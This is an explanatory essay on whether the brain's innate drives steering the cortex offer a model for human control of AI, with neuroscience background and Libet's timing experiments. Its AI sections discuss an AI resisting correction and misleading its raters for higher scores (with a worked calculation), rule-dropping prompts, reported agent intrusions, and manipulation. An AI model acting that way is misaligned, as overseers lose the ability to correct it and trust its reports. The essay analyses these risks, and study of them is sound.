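The cortex also has to plan, and Byrnes's account of this is more speculative. He uses "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment. Suppose someone walking to the gym thinks of going to a café instead. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors predict how likely this thought is to lead to things such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or tears, and estimate how good it is overall. The innate circuits cannot represent a café, but they can respond to a prediction of sweetness. They combine the predictions with their own information about hunger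 or pain and send back a signal that the thought is good or bad. If it is good, the thought persists and can control movement, so the person turns round; if it is bad, the thought fades and the cortex produces another.

Experience then corrects the predictions. If the café is closed, there is no sweet taste, and the assessor makes a lower prediction next time. The cortex also becomes more likely to produce the kinds of thought that led to a good signal.

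### Shame before an admired colleague

An essay in the magazine Asterisk about Byrnes's work gives a harder example. A scientist makes a mistake in front of another scientist whose work he admires, and feels ashamed. According to Byrnes, the bad feeling comes largely from innate circuits, but these circuits have no concept of a scientist, admiration or a mistake. The puzzle is a case of the "symbol grounding problem", Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how symbols become connected to the things they stand for.

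In Byrnes's model, the connection forms through learning. Suppose, for illustration, that an innate circuit responds to an angry face or a harsh voice with a flushed face and a sinking feeling. One Thought Assessor learns to predict this reaction from the activity of many cortical neurons. When a parent shouts at a child for breaking a cup, some of the active neurons represent the cup, some the kitchen, and some the parent's disapproval. After many scoldings in different places, only disapproval has reliably predicted the reaction, so the assessor keeps its connections to the disapproval neurons and the others weaken. As the child's concepts grow, the assessor starts responding to a more abstract idea, roughly "somebody important thinks less of me."

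Years later, the scientist notices his mistake and this idea becomes active. The assessor predicts the reaction and the innate circuits produce it, so he blushes even though his colleague hasn't frowned. The unpleasant signal also makes him more likely to check his figures next time. The innate circuits are reacting to his cortex's interpretation of the scene, so most of the shame should go if he finds out that his colleague was reading her email and missed the mistake.

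### Learning from prediction errors

The best-supported part of this picture is a signal that marks an outcome as better or worse than expected. Researchers call it the reward-prediction error, and write it as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the reward that the animal expects from its current situation, r is the reward it now receives, and V(s′) is the reward it expects from the situation that follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The animal then corrects its expectation by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

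new V(s) = V(s) + αδ.

Suppose a monkey has seen a light followed by juice a few times. The juice is worth 1, the light has a learned value of 0.4, and the monkey expects nothing after the juice. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.2, the light's value rises to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. If the juice does not arrive the next time, the error is −0.52 and the value falls to about 0.42. After many rewarded trials, the value approaches 1 and the juice produces almost no error.

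Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that many dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. Before training, the neurons fire when juice arrives. After training, they fire at the signal that predicts juice and no longer respond to the juice itself. If the juice doesn't come, their firing dips at the moment it was due.

Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether these signals cause learning. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward, because there is no error to learn from. When the researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the reward arrived, the rats learned about the new cue.

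The formula takes the reward r as given and doesn't explain why juice is rewarding. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) showed how much a reward's value can depend on the state of the body. Their rats learned that one lever signaled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt water again.

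The simple update rule can't explain this, because the lever's value should have stayed low until the rats had a better experience with it. Byrnes explains it with two assessors, one that predicts the lever is bad in general and another that predicts a taste of salt. In a salt-starved animal, the innate circuits respond to the salt prediction and override the general one. Other explanations are possible, but the experiment shows that a bodily need can immediately change an animal's response to a learned cue.

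### How well the evidence supports Byrnes's model

Researchers have found hypothalamic circuits for social needs as well as for hunger. Asterisk describes work by Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on neurons that make isolation unpleasant for mice and lead them to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology found another circuit that helps control mating. These findings support Byrnes's view that social motives have innate roots.

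This is harder to check in people because the human hypothalamus is too small for brain scanners to image well, according to a researcher interviewed for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. The researcher also notes that bullied animals become more wary of other animals, so even instinctive reactions change with experience. Byrnes's model can allow for this, since learned predictions feed into the innate circuits, but then we can't tell from a reaction alone how much of it is innate.

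Cell types offer less direct evidence. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types. Asterisk argues that Byrnes's model predicts this, because a collection of instincts needs many specialised cell types, while a general learning system can reuse a few. But breathing, hormones and reflexes also need specialised circuits, so the count would probably be high even if few of these cells helped train the cortex.

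Songbirds provide better evidence that brains can generate their own rewards. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals diminish, and it performs the song as it has learned it. The bird gets no food for hitting the right note, so its brain must be comparing the sound with a memory. Byrnes thinks that something like a Thought Assessor makes the comparison, but the neural recordings don't establish this.

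Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the mushroom body, a learning centre. This suggests that one brain can have many separate teaching signals. Byrnes proposes hundreds or thousands of assessors in people, mostly in the striatum and nearby structures, but nobody has identified such a set. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to his theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". Byrnes subtitled his latest account of the social instincts, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), "a sketch".

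### Damasio's patients and the gambling task

If innate reactions guide thought, people who lose the connection between the two should be able to reason well but choose badly. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who seemed to fit this prediction. They had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which is connected to the amygdala and hypothalamus. One of them, whom Damasio called Elliot, lost part of this region when surgeons removed a brain tumour. He still did well on intelligence tests, but he lost his job, then lost his savings in a bad business venture, and he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort a set of documents. He described his misfortunes with little emotion.

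Damasio's explanation was the somatic marker hypothesis. When an option has turned out badly before, thinking of it again brings back part of the bodily reaction, such as a faster heartbeat or sweating palms. The reaction marks the option as bad before the person has worked out why, which narrows the choices. Damasio also allowed for an "as-if loop", in which the brain simulates the reaction without involving the body.

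To test such patients, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) devised the Iowa Gambling Task. Participants start with $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how many draws they will get. Every card wins money, and some also carry a loss.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in every 10 cards | Net result per 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
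| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy participants began by sampling all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B.

In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues also measured how much the participants sweated, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they understood. The ten healthy participants began to sweat more before drawing from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The six patients never developed this sweating response, and three of them still chose from the bad decks after working out which ones were bad.

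Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) doubted that the healthy participants were acting on unconscious signals. The original interviewers had asked broad questions, such as how participants felt about the game. Maia and McClelland asked detailed ones, including how much participants expected to win or lose from each deck. People who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain their choices. Sweating could still have helped them learn, but the experiment no longer showed that this bodily response came before conscious knowledge.

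The order of the cards suggests another explanation for the patients' behaviour. Decks A and B begin with several large wins and no losses, so players learn to prefer them and later have to unlearn that preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the large losses appeared early. Patients with ventromedial damage then performed as well as healthy people. They may have had trouble reversing what they had learned, rather than being insensitive to future losses in general.

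People don't always sweat more before choosing the worse option, either. Ian Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the task so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Participants sweated more before drawing from the good decks but still chose them. Their sweating seemed to reflect the size of the stakes.

Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence (2006) reviewed this research in *The somatic marker hypothesis*. They discussed people who did well on the task despite a disease that prevents the normal bodily reactions. The as-if loop could explain this, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to refute. They concluded that the hypothesis still had some merit but needed better evidence. The patients show that a person can keep a high IQ and lose the ability to make sensible choices, but the gambling task doesn't show that sensible choices normally depend on innate bodily signals.

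### How the cortex regulates drives

The cortex also influences the drives. Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) studied this in dieters, who rated foods for taste and health in a brain scanner. The researchers picked one food that each dieter had given middling ratings, and the dieter then chose between it and each of the others. Nineteen people regularly turned down tasty but unhealthy foods, and 18 mostly followed taste.

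In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with how much a person wanted the food. This activity reflected both health and taste in the 19 people with good self-control, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is further up and to the side, was more active when people resisted temptation, and its activity was linked to changes in the ventromedial region. Hare and colleagues took this to mean that the dorsolateral region adds long-term considerations such as health to the value of the food.

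Brain scans alone can't show that one region controls another, so Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt part of the left prefrontal cortex. Participants then more often chose a small immediate sum of money over a larger later one. Their ratings of how attractive the sums were did not change, so the disruption seems to have affected their ability to act on what they valued.

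Neither experiment shows a conflict between a rational cortex and an animal core. The dieters' wish for a tasty snack and their restraint both showed up in the prefrontal cortex. Cesario and colleagues argue that all animals have to weigh an immediate benefit against another they could have instead, and that taking the immediate one can be sensible. Their example is the well-known test in which a child can eat one marshmallow at once or wait and get two. If the experimenter has already been unreliable, the child has a good reason not to wait.

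People can also change an emotion by reinterpreting what caused it, which psychologists call reappraisal. Someone looking at a photograph of an injured man might tell herself that he is getting good care and will recover. Jason Buhle and colleagues (2014) combined 48 brain-imaging studies of reappraisal and found that it consistently increased activity in frontal and parietal areas that support attention and planning, and reduced activity in the amygdala. This fits the shame example, in which a new interpretation changes the prediction that reaches the innate circuits. But Byrnes places most of the amygdala in the learning subsystem, so reduced amygdala activity doesn't show that the cortex has switched off an innate drive.

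Reappraisal, which means changing how one thinks about a situation, has a modest effect on emotion. Thomas Webb, Eleanor Miles and Paschal Sheeran (2012) pooled 306 comparisons of methods for regulating emotion and found that reappraisal reduced the emotional response by about 0.36 standard deviations on average. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person using reappraisal would react less strongly than about 64 per cent of people not using it.

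Byrnes compares the two subsystems to interlocking gears in one machine, and he would not describe any of this as the cortex breaking free of the innate drives. His example is a hunger striker, who seems to set a principle against an instinct. Byrnes argues that the desire for freedom also grows out of innate drives, including social ones such as pride, and competes with hunger as sleepiness might. Planning supports the desire for freedom more than it supports hunger, because people who think about themselves also tend to think about how they look to others.

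He is probably right that reasons must end in something that simply feels good or bad. His claim that this feeling always comes from an innate drive is much harder to test, because one can suggest a drive behind almost any goal. Even if he is right, the same drive can lead to very different behavior. A desire for respect might lead one person to refuse food in prison and another to become a prison guard.

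### Whether the cortex serves the limbic system

Innate circuits help determine which outcomes feel good or bad, and dopamine signals shape what the animal learns to pursue. The saying that the cortex serves the limbic system is right about this influence, but "limbic system" is the wrong name for its source. The best evidence for innate drives concerns the hypothalamus and brainstem, whereas much of the limbic system learns from experience, and the region whose damage badly impaired Elliot's judgment is part of the cortex.

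"Serves" is misleading too, because innate circuits reward certain signals rather than issue plans. Sweetness is rewarding because it usually means sugar, but saccharin also activates the tongue's sweet receptors. A person can therefore enjoy a diet drink that provides almost none of the energy the taste evolved to detect.

The steering subsystem also depends on the cortex for much of its information. It can detect pain, cold or a looming shape for itself, but to detect a colleague's low opinion it relies on predictions built from concepts the cortex has learned. If those predictions are wrong, a person may feel ashamed of a mistake that nobody noticed.

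## Whether the brain comparison supports human control of AI

Simple circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem influence what a far more capable cortex learns to pursue. Several writers have taken this as a model for people and AI. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In the brain, a less intelligent system directs a more intelligent one, the cortex.
2. People could stand to AI as that less intelligent system stands to the cortex.
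3. So less intelligent people could direct a more intelligent AI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is modest, because "could" leaves open how likely people are to succeed in directing AI. The brain research supports the first premise if "directs" means supplying needs and rewards, since innate circuits don't make the cortex's plans. The second premise is harder to support because people differ from innate circuits, and AI differs from a cortex, in ways that affect whether people or AI end up in control.

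### Musk's third layer

Elon Musk, whose companies make AI systems and brain implants, made this argument in a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. When Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, Musk answered that there is some argument for humans as a "source of will". He said the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but works largely to make it happy, for instance by finding it sex and tasty food. He described phones and laptops as a third layer that already helps with this, citing the dating app Tinder. In a benign future, he said, AI would belong to that layer, and wants would pass from the limbic system to the cortex and then to the machines.

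Musk's anatomy comes from a discredited layered model of the brain, but his argument doesn't depend on it, since the hypothalamus could fill the role he gives the limbic system. His account of goals is a bigger problem. When Fridman objected that people also want to relieve suffering, Musk replied that only some do, and then described "fairly cerebral" goals of his own, such as understanding the universe. Byrnes would probably trace that goal to innate curiosity, but the innate circuit would have supplied only a general drive, and Musk's cortex would have chosen what to direct it at. AI, as a third layer, might choose its own goals in the same way. Musk gives no reason why it would leave that choice to people, and describes only what AI would do if it were benign.

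### Barak's interface

*Do We Still Need Scientists?* (2026), by Tomer Barak, focuses more on the connection between the layers. Barak, who advises a brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on AI, thinks people will keep a role like the limbic system's because they have bodies, moral intuitions and a stake in what happens. He doubts that any reasoning system could work out what matters from first principles.

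Barak models the connection on the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. He says the ACC detects conflicts between emotional and reasoned judgments, learns from how earlier conflicts turned out, keeps attention on slow problems, and sends signals back to both sides. Neuroscientists still disagree about how to describe the ACC's function, so this is one interpretation.

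Barak's interface would do more than pass text back and forth, as a chat window does. Suppose the AI recommends a biopsy to the doctor with the feverish patient. The interface has recorded that the patient dreads surgery and how much weight the doctor gives that, so it flags the conflict. It also shows that the AI was wrong in four of its last ten rare cases, however confident it sounded. Because surgery is a serious step, the interface holds the order until the doctor writes down her reasons. Later it records whether she or the AI was right, and adjusts how much weight each gets next time.

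Barak acknowledges that nobody has fully built such a system. It would help with oversight, but it wouldn't keep the doctor in charge. After detecting a disagreement, the interface would give more weight to whichever side had the better record, so the doctor would have less and less influence if the AI kept improving. Somebody would also have to build the interface's model of her values, and could get it wrong.

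A LessWrong post building on Barak's essay applies the brain comparison to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. The post argues that emotional signals shape a plan while the cortex is still forming it, whereas developers mostly add values to an AI late, through feedback and instructions. It links this to failures such as prompts that get a model to drop its rules. It calls for human values to influence every stage of an AI's processing, which would preserve "limbic authority". The main evidence is the behaviour of Damasio's patients, which has other possible explanations, and the post cites no experiment that compares AI systems given their values early and late.

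The brain is also a poor model for one party's authority over another, because its parts influence each other. The dieters' prefrontal cortex factored health into how much they valued a snack, and people can calm an emotion by reinterpreting its cause. If an AI related to people as the cortex relates to the drives, it would sometimes restrain them. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, accept this and treat a person and an AI as one cognitive system whose parts regulate each other. They expect safety to come from that mutual regulation, with people still setting the goals.

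Gutoreva and her co-authors suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, which is how much knowing one's decisions reduces uncertainty about the other's. This measure is symmetric, so a user who copies an AI can get the same score as an AI that obeys its user. They also suggest checking how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, which would reveal more about who is following whom.

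### Hinton's mother and LeCun's instincts

In a speech in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton used a different precedent, a mother controlled by her baby. He called it "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, 2025). "Only" is too strong, since LeCun had already pointed to leaders who employ people smarter than themselves. But the gap in intelligence between a manager and a brilliant employee is small compared with the one Hinton has in mind.

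Hinton expects capable AI systems to try to stay alive and gain control, so he wants developers to give them something like maternal instincts. An AI might be able to rewrite itself and delete the instinct, but Hinton said most of these "AI mothers" wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is plausible, since an AI would judge a proposed change by the values it already had. But the AI would protect a badly made instinct just as well. If it cared about people's comfort but not their freedom, it might resist correction. Entrepreneur reported that Hinton didn't know how to build maternal instincts into AI.

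LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of objective-driven AI. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants hardwired objectives to serve the role that instincts serve in animals. They would include subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He added that parental instincts spill over to other species, so that people and many animals protect helpless creatures they might otherwise eat. This spillover answers the objection that an AI would not be related to the people it looked after. However, it is unreliable, since a family that bottle-feeds one lamb may still eat another.

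LeCun lists obedience among the guardrails, while Hinton thinks people can't keep a much smarter machine submissive. Obedience can also conflict with empathy. If a patient refuses an operation that would save her life, an obedient AI accepts her decision, but a motherly one may not. LeCun's design would need a rule for such cases, and Byrnes objected that the design leaves the innate drives unspecified.

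Hinton's example of a mother and her baby offers the same precedent as the brain. A mother responds to her baby's cry because circuits in her own brain make it hard to ignore, and a baby has little power over an adult who doesn't respond. In both cases the steering circuits are inside the creature being steered. In Musk's and Barak's versions, people do the steering from outside the machine. Hinton and LeCun would build the drives into the AI, which is closer to how brains work. But then the drives do the steering, and people benefit only if the designers chose them well. A reader of the LessWrong post similarly objected that Byrnes's idea of a desire system that steers a belief system would probably move the alignment problem into the desire system.

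Some researchers want to learn from nature how to make such drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, which could turn Hinton's proposal into a research programme. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) guesses that the human drives behind compassion are equivalent to a few hundred lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and says that nobody knows what those lines are. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems with good social motives probably can too. Even if researchers worked out how to supply those motives, the resulting AI would be kind but might not do what people told it to.

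### Two systems in one body

The hypothalamus and the cortex survive or die together. An animal whose cortex did not respond to hunger would starve, so natural selection removed animals in which the two worked against each other. The LessWrong reader points out that Barak's analysis leaves out this shared dependence, and that a superintelligent AI might be able to run a civilisation without humans.

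AI depends on people today because they make its chips and run its power stations. That dependence is a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to obey them. A dairy farmer depends on his cows and still decides when to milk them. AI's dependence could also end if machines learned to maintain themselves, whereas the cortex cannot live without the brainstem.

Even if AI becomes part of the self, as Gutoreva and her co-authors propose, it may not share its user's fate. An assistant that has learned one person's habits usually runs on a company's servers, and the company's model keeps running after that person dies.

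### Rewards during training and instructions afterwards

Innate circuits send reward signals throughout an animal's life and can change what it will want next year. Most people who use AI instruct a system that has already finished its main training, so their instructions change its goal only for the moment. If a user tells a chatbot to be brief, it writes less in that conversation, but its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay the same.

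Developers are in a better position than users. In the essay that Byrnes was answering, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose wrote, "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives this claim some support. People rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the model until that network gives it high scores.

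Byrnes replies that this method captures adults' preferences, which differ from innate drives. For example, he theorizes that an innate circuit makes babies laugh when they sense slight danger but are basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo, and that an adult's sense of humour grows out of this reaction over many years. A network trained on adults' ratings of jokes learns the adult taste but not the drive behind it. This difference weakens the claim that developers are repeating the process that makes most people kind, though Byrnes doesn't say it makes AI dangerous, and he allows that the method may capture adult preferences well.

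The "we" in Pope and Belrose's sentence is mainly developers and the people they hire as raters, who influence the rewards. Ordinary users have little say in them. If the comparison with innate circuits supports anyone's control over AI, it supports control by the companies that train it.

An AI that never stopped learning would be more like a brain, and people could keep rewarding it while it was in use. But continual learning would weaken another of Pope and Belrose's arguments, that engineers can reset an AI's memory and repeat a test exactly. Byrnes notes that even reading the morning newspaper would make such a system slightly different from the one engineers had tested. Engineers could test copies of it at intervals, but they couldn't know in advance what it would learn next.

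### Contraception, sweeteners and drugs

Rewards that continue throughout life can still fail to achieve their purpose. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but a reward for having grandchildren would come too late to teach a young animal anything. Asterisk explains that evolution instead produced rewards for intermediate things, such as food, warmth and play. For most of human history, people who pursued sex and sweet foods also tended to have children and get energy.

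People have since found ways to get the reward without the result. Contraception separates sex from pregnancy, and the sweetener sucralose provides almost no energy. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) summarises how Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use such examples in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who knew only that natural selection had shaped humans would have found it very hard to predict that they would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as hard to predict from an AI's training what it will want in new circumstances.

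Understanding the purpose of a reward doesn't make anyone adopt that purpose. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Max Harms, notes that people use birth control even though they can see that it conflicts with what evolution was "trying" to achieve. An AI could also understand exactly what its designers meant and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded.

Contraception is a failure only if the standard is reproduction, which natural selection favors. The innate drive rewards sex, and couples who use contraception still have sex, so the drive still steers them. If people are to AI what innate drives are to the cortex, contraception is an example of successful control. But most people who build or use AI want something beyond the reward they set up. A hospital that rewards an AI for scoring well on a diagnosis test does so because it wants patients to recover.

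Drug addiction does not serve even the brain's basic drives. Heroin produces an intense reward without food, warmth or company, and an addicted person may neglect all three. Asterisk suggests that addiction is a fault in how the brain teaches itself, in which the machinery that evaluates outcomes gets stuck in a loop or becomes badly calibrated. An AI with access to the record of its own rewards might have a similar shortcut. It could also get high ratings by misleading the people who give them.

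A calculation with invented numbers shows when an AI would get higher ratings by misleading the people who control it. Suppose training rewards an AI for the ratings a manager gives its reports. An honest report that a project has failed gets 4 out of 10. A false report of success gets 9 if she believes it and 0 if she finds out. If she detects a fraction p of the false reports, they average 9(1 − p). Honest reports get a higher average only when p is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. An AI that became better at writing convincing reports would lower p, unless the manager also became better at checking them.

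These examples show that steering can fail, but they don't show that it usually does. Most people still eat when they are hungry, and despite contraception there are more than eight billion humans. Neither hunger nor contraception proves whether people will succeed in steering AI.

### Being served and being in control

If the designers get the drives right and AI keeps everybody happy, people would be well served, but they might not be in control. The difference between being served and being in control appears when the two sides disagree. A pet cat gets food, warmth and medical care, but its owner decides whether to have it neutered. Similarly, a baby can bring its mother to the cot at night, but it can't refuse a vaccination.

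Hinton seems to accept this. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes him saying that people need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants". TechCentral.ie (2026) reports his explanation that you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother". His word "controlled" is therefore misleading. A baby can direct its mother to some extent, because she aims at its welfare and responds when it cries, but it can't oversee her, because it can't judge whether she has chosen the right medicine or stop her from giving it. Hinton has also warned that a superintelligent AI could manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets. Loving parents use sweets too, so an AI's affection for people wouldn't rule out manipulation.

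Musk's version has the same weakness. A diet drink can satisfy the limbic system, so the limbic system isn't governing anything. If people related to AI exactly as the innate circuits relate to the cortex, they would influence what AI pursued but have very little oversight of it. Someone might still prefer rule by a kind superintelligence to rule by human politicians, but that would be a reason to give up control, so it can't support the forecast that people will keep it.

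People have an advantage over the hypothalamus because they can think about what the other system is doing. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports a stronger claim by Andrew Ng, co-founder of the education company Coursera. Ng said that people have built up decades of context about their lives and businesses, and he sees no plausible way for AI to close the gap for many decades. If he is right, people won't need the brain comparison for a long time, because it was meant to show how they could direct machines that understand more than they do.

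### What engineers can do that evolution could not

The best reply to these objections is that AI has designers, whereas evolution couldn't examine a brain, find a fault and plan a repair. Pope and Belrose argue that if people could observe and modify everything in a child's brain, they could calculate which connections to change to get the behaviour they wanted. Parents can only use role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. Developers can make such calculations for an AI using gradient descent, which works out how a small change in each weight would affect a score, then shifts all the weights in the direction that improves it. Developers also choose the training data, while genes don't control what a child will see.

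Byrnes agrees that developers can read and adjust every weight, but he distinguishes this from understanding what the weights do. He says it might take decades of work to give a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" instead of "banana". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares the task to predicting a person's behaviour from a string of DNA, and adds that engineers know even less about how weights produce behaviour. Gradient descent doesn't require such understanding, but it improves only the score that engineers give it, so a fault that never affects the score can remain.

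The most worrying case is an AI that secretly plans to kill people. Pope and Belrose argue that gradient descent would break up the circuits behind such a plan, because it could repurpose them to improve the AI's training score. Byrnes answers that people can keep a secret desire for years even though their brains are always learning. He suspects that the brain revises desires with a cruder method than gradient descent, so his example mainly challenges their argument as applied to brain-like AI. He says that many of their arguments seem plausible for systems trained like current language models.

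In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' computers, even though both companies could read every weight in their own models. Hinton, at the same Las Vegas conference a year after his "mothers" speech, called the recent escapes "scary" and, according to Buntz, said that AI systems were doing things people did not intend. The developers could at least investigate, retrain the models or withdraw them, which no one could do while the brain was evolving.

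### Possibility and likelihood

The brain shows that a less intelligent part can steer a more intelligent one. This refutes one argument against human control of AI, that the more intelligent party must always end up in charge. The human hypothalamus weighs about four grams and can't form the concept of a café, yet it helps determine whether a person walks to one.

One example can't show how likely people are to keep control of AI, and this one is also biased. Animals whose cortex neglected food, danger or mating left few descendants, so the brains scientists can study come from lines in which the cortex was steered well enough. Barak observes that the connection between the brain's systems took evolution hundreds of millions of years and still fails under stress, trauma and illness, while people are attempting something similar with AI in about a decade. Asterisk cautions that even a complete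 understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence. Evolution could also continue however many individual animals died, but developers who lost control of an AI more capable than themselves might not get another attempt.

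## Whether conscious decisions start actions

People can direct a machine only if they have some control over what they do themselves. Someone who wants an AI system to analyse a drug trial has to type the request, and most people assume that a conscious decision starts the typing. Since the 1980s, brain recordings have seemed to show that the brain starts preparing a movement before the person is aware of deciding to make it. If all human action worked like this, "under human control" couldn't mean that conscious decisions start the process. It would have to mean something else, such as that the result depends on what people value and that they can stop it.

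### Libet's clock

Electrodes on the scalp detect a slow build-up of electrical activity before a person makes a movement without an external prompt. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke described this "readiness potential" in 1965, and it can begin a second or more before the movement. The American physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know when the conscious decision occurs. Libet (1999) later wrote that, on the traditional view of free will, the decision should come before the build-up or at its start, and so command the brain to act.

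Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested this with college students who sat facing a small round screen. The experiment went as follows:

1. A spot of light circles the screen like the second hand of a clock, but takes only 2.56 seconds to go round.
2. The student waits for at least one full circle, then flicks the right wrist or fingers whenever the urge comes, without planning the moment.
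3. Electrodes on the forearm detect the muscle's activity, which marks time zero.
4. The student reports where the spot was at the first awareness of wanting to move.
5. After 40 movements, a computer lines up the brain recordings at time zero and averages them, because a single readiness potential is hard to see among the brain's other activity.

In separate runs, the students reported when they became aware of actually moving. The averages come from five students.

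| Event | Time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, some movements planned | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, no movements planned | 535 ms |
| Student reports wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Student reports moving | 86 ms |

Libet and colleagues found that students' brain activity began to build up about 340 milliseconds before the moment the students reported wanting to move, even when they said that every movement had been spontaneous. The researchers concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously.

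The last row of the table shows that the students' clock reports contain some error, since nobody can notice a movement before it happens. To estimate the error, the researchers gave the students faint pulses on the hand at random times. On average, the students reported these about 47 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this puts the urge about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which slightly widens the gap between the start of brain activity and the urge.

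Haggard and Libet later explained the reasoning. If the conscious intention came before the readiness potential, it could be the cause of the brain's preparation. If it came afterwards, it must be a consequence of brain activity "rather than the cause of it". But an intention can result from earlier brain activity and still cause what follows, just as a domino knocked over by the one before it can knock over the next. Libet's timings are evidence against a conscious decision starting the whole sequence, but they don't show whether the decision is a necessary step in it.

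### How reliable the timings are

Five students are a small basis for a conclusion about human freedom. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) covers 43 later and earlier studies with 804 participants, but only six of them, with 53 participants, measured the gap between the start of brain activity and the conscious intention. In those six, brain activity began on average 479 milliseconds before the intention (95 per cent confidence interval 344 to 614). Because the studies differed so much, Braun and colleagues estimated that the true gap in another such study could be anywhere from 116 to 842 milliseconds. The six studies therefore support the order that Libet reported, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

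The reported moment of deciding is the weakest measurement. In two series of experiments that Braun and colleagues discuss, people who first practised reporting the time of their movements later reported intending to move well before they moved, as Libet's students did. People who began by reporting their intentions gave nearly the same time for the intention and the movement. Libet's students reported the urge to move as coming about 50 milliseconds earlier if they had already reported movement times that day, a difference he thought too small to matter. William Banks and Eve Isham (2009) played a beep shortly after each button press, and found that a later beep led people to report a later decision. A beep after the press can't change when someone decided, so people must partly infer the time of their decision from what happens afterwards.

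The result also depends on which brain signal researchers measure. Before a hand movement, the readiness potential becomes stronger on the opposite side of the head, which suggests that the brain is preparing that particular hand. When Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller (2002) timed this one-sided signal, the reported intention came before it. The earlier build-up might therefore be a general readiness to act soon.

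### Predicting a choice from a brain scan

A gap of a few hundred milliseconds is small enough for errors in the clock to matter. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues looked for much earlier signals, and for signals that would reveal which of two actions a person would choose.

Their participants lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. They pressed a button with the left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They took about 22 seconds on average to press, and in nearly nine cases out of ten they reported deciding within the last second before the press.

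The researchers then used a computer program to tell left from right presses by the pattern of activity in small patches of the brain. They trained it on nine runs of each person's data and tested it on the tenth. Using activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, the program predicted the presses better than chance from seven seconds before the reported decision. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind the activity of neurons, so Soon and colleagues estimated that the predictive activity began up to ten seconds before the reported decision.

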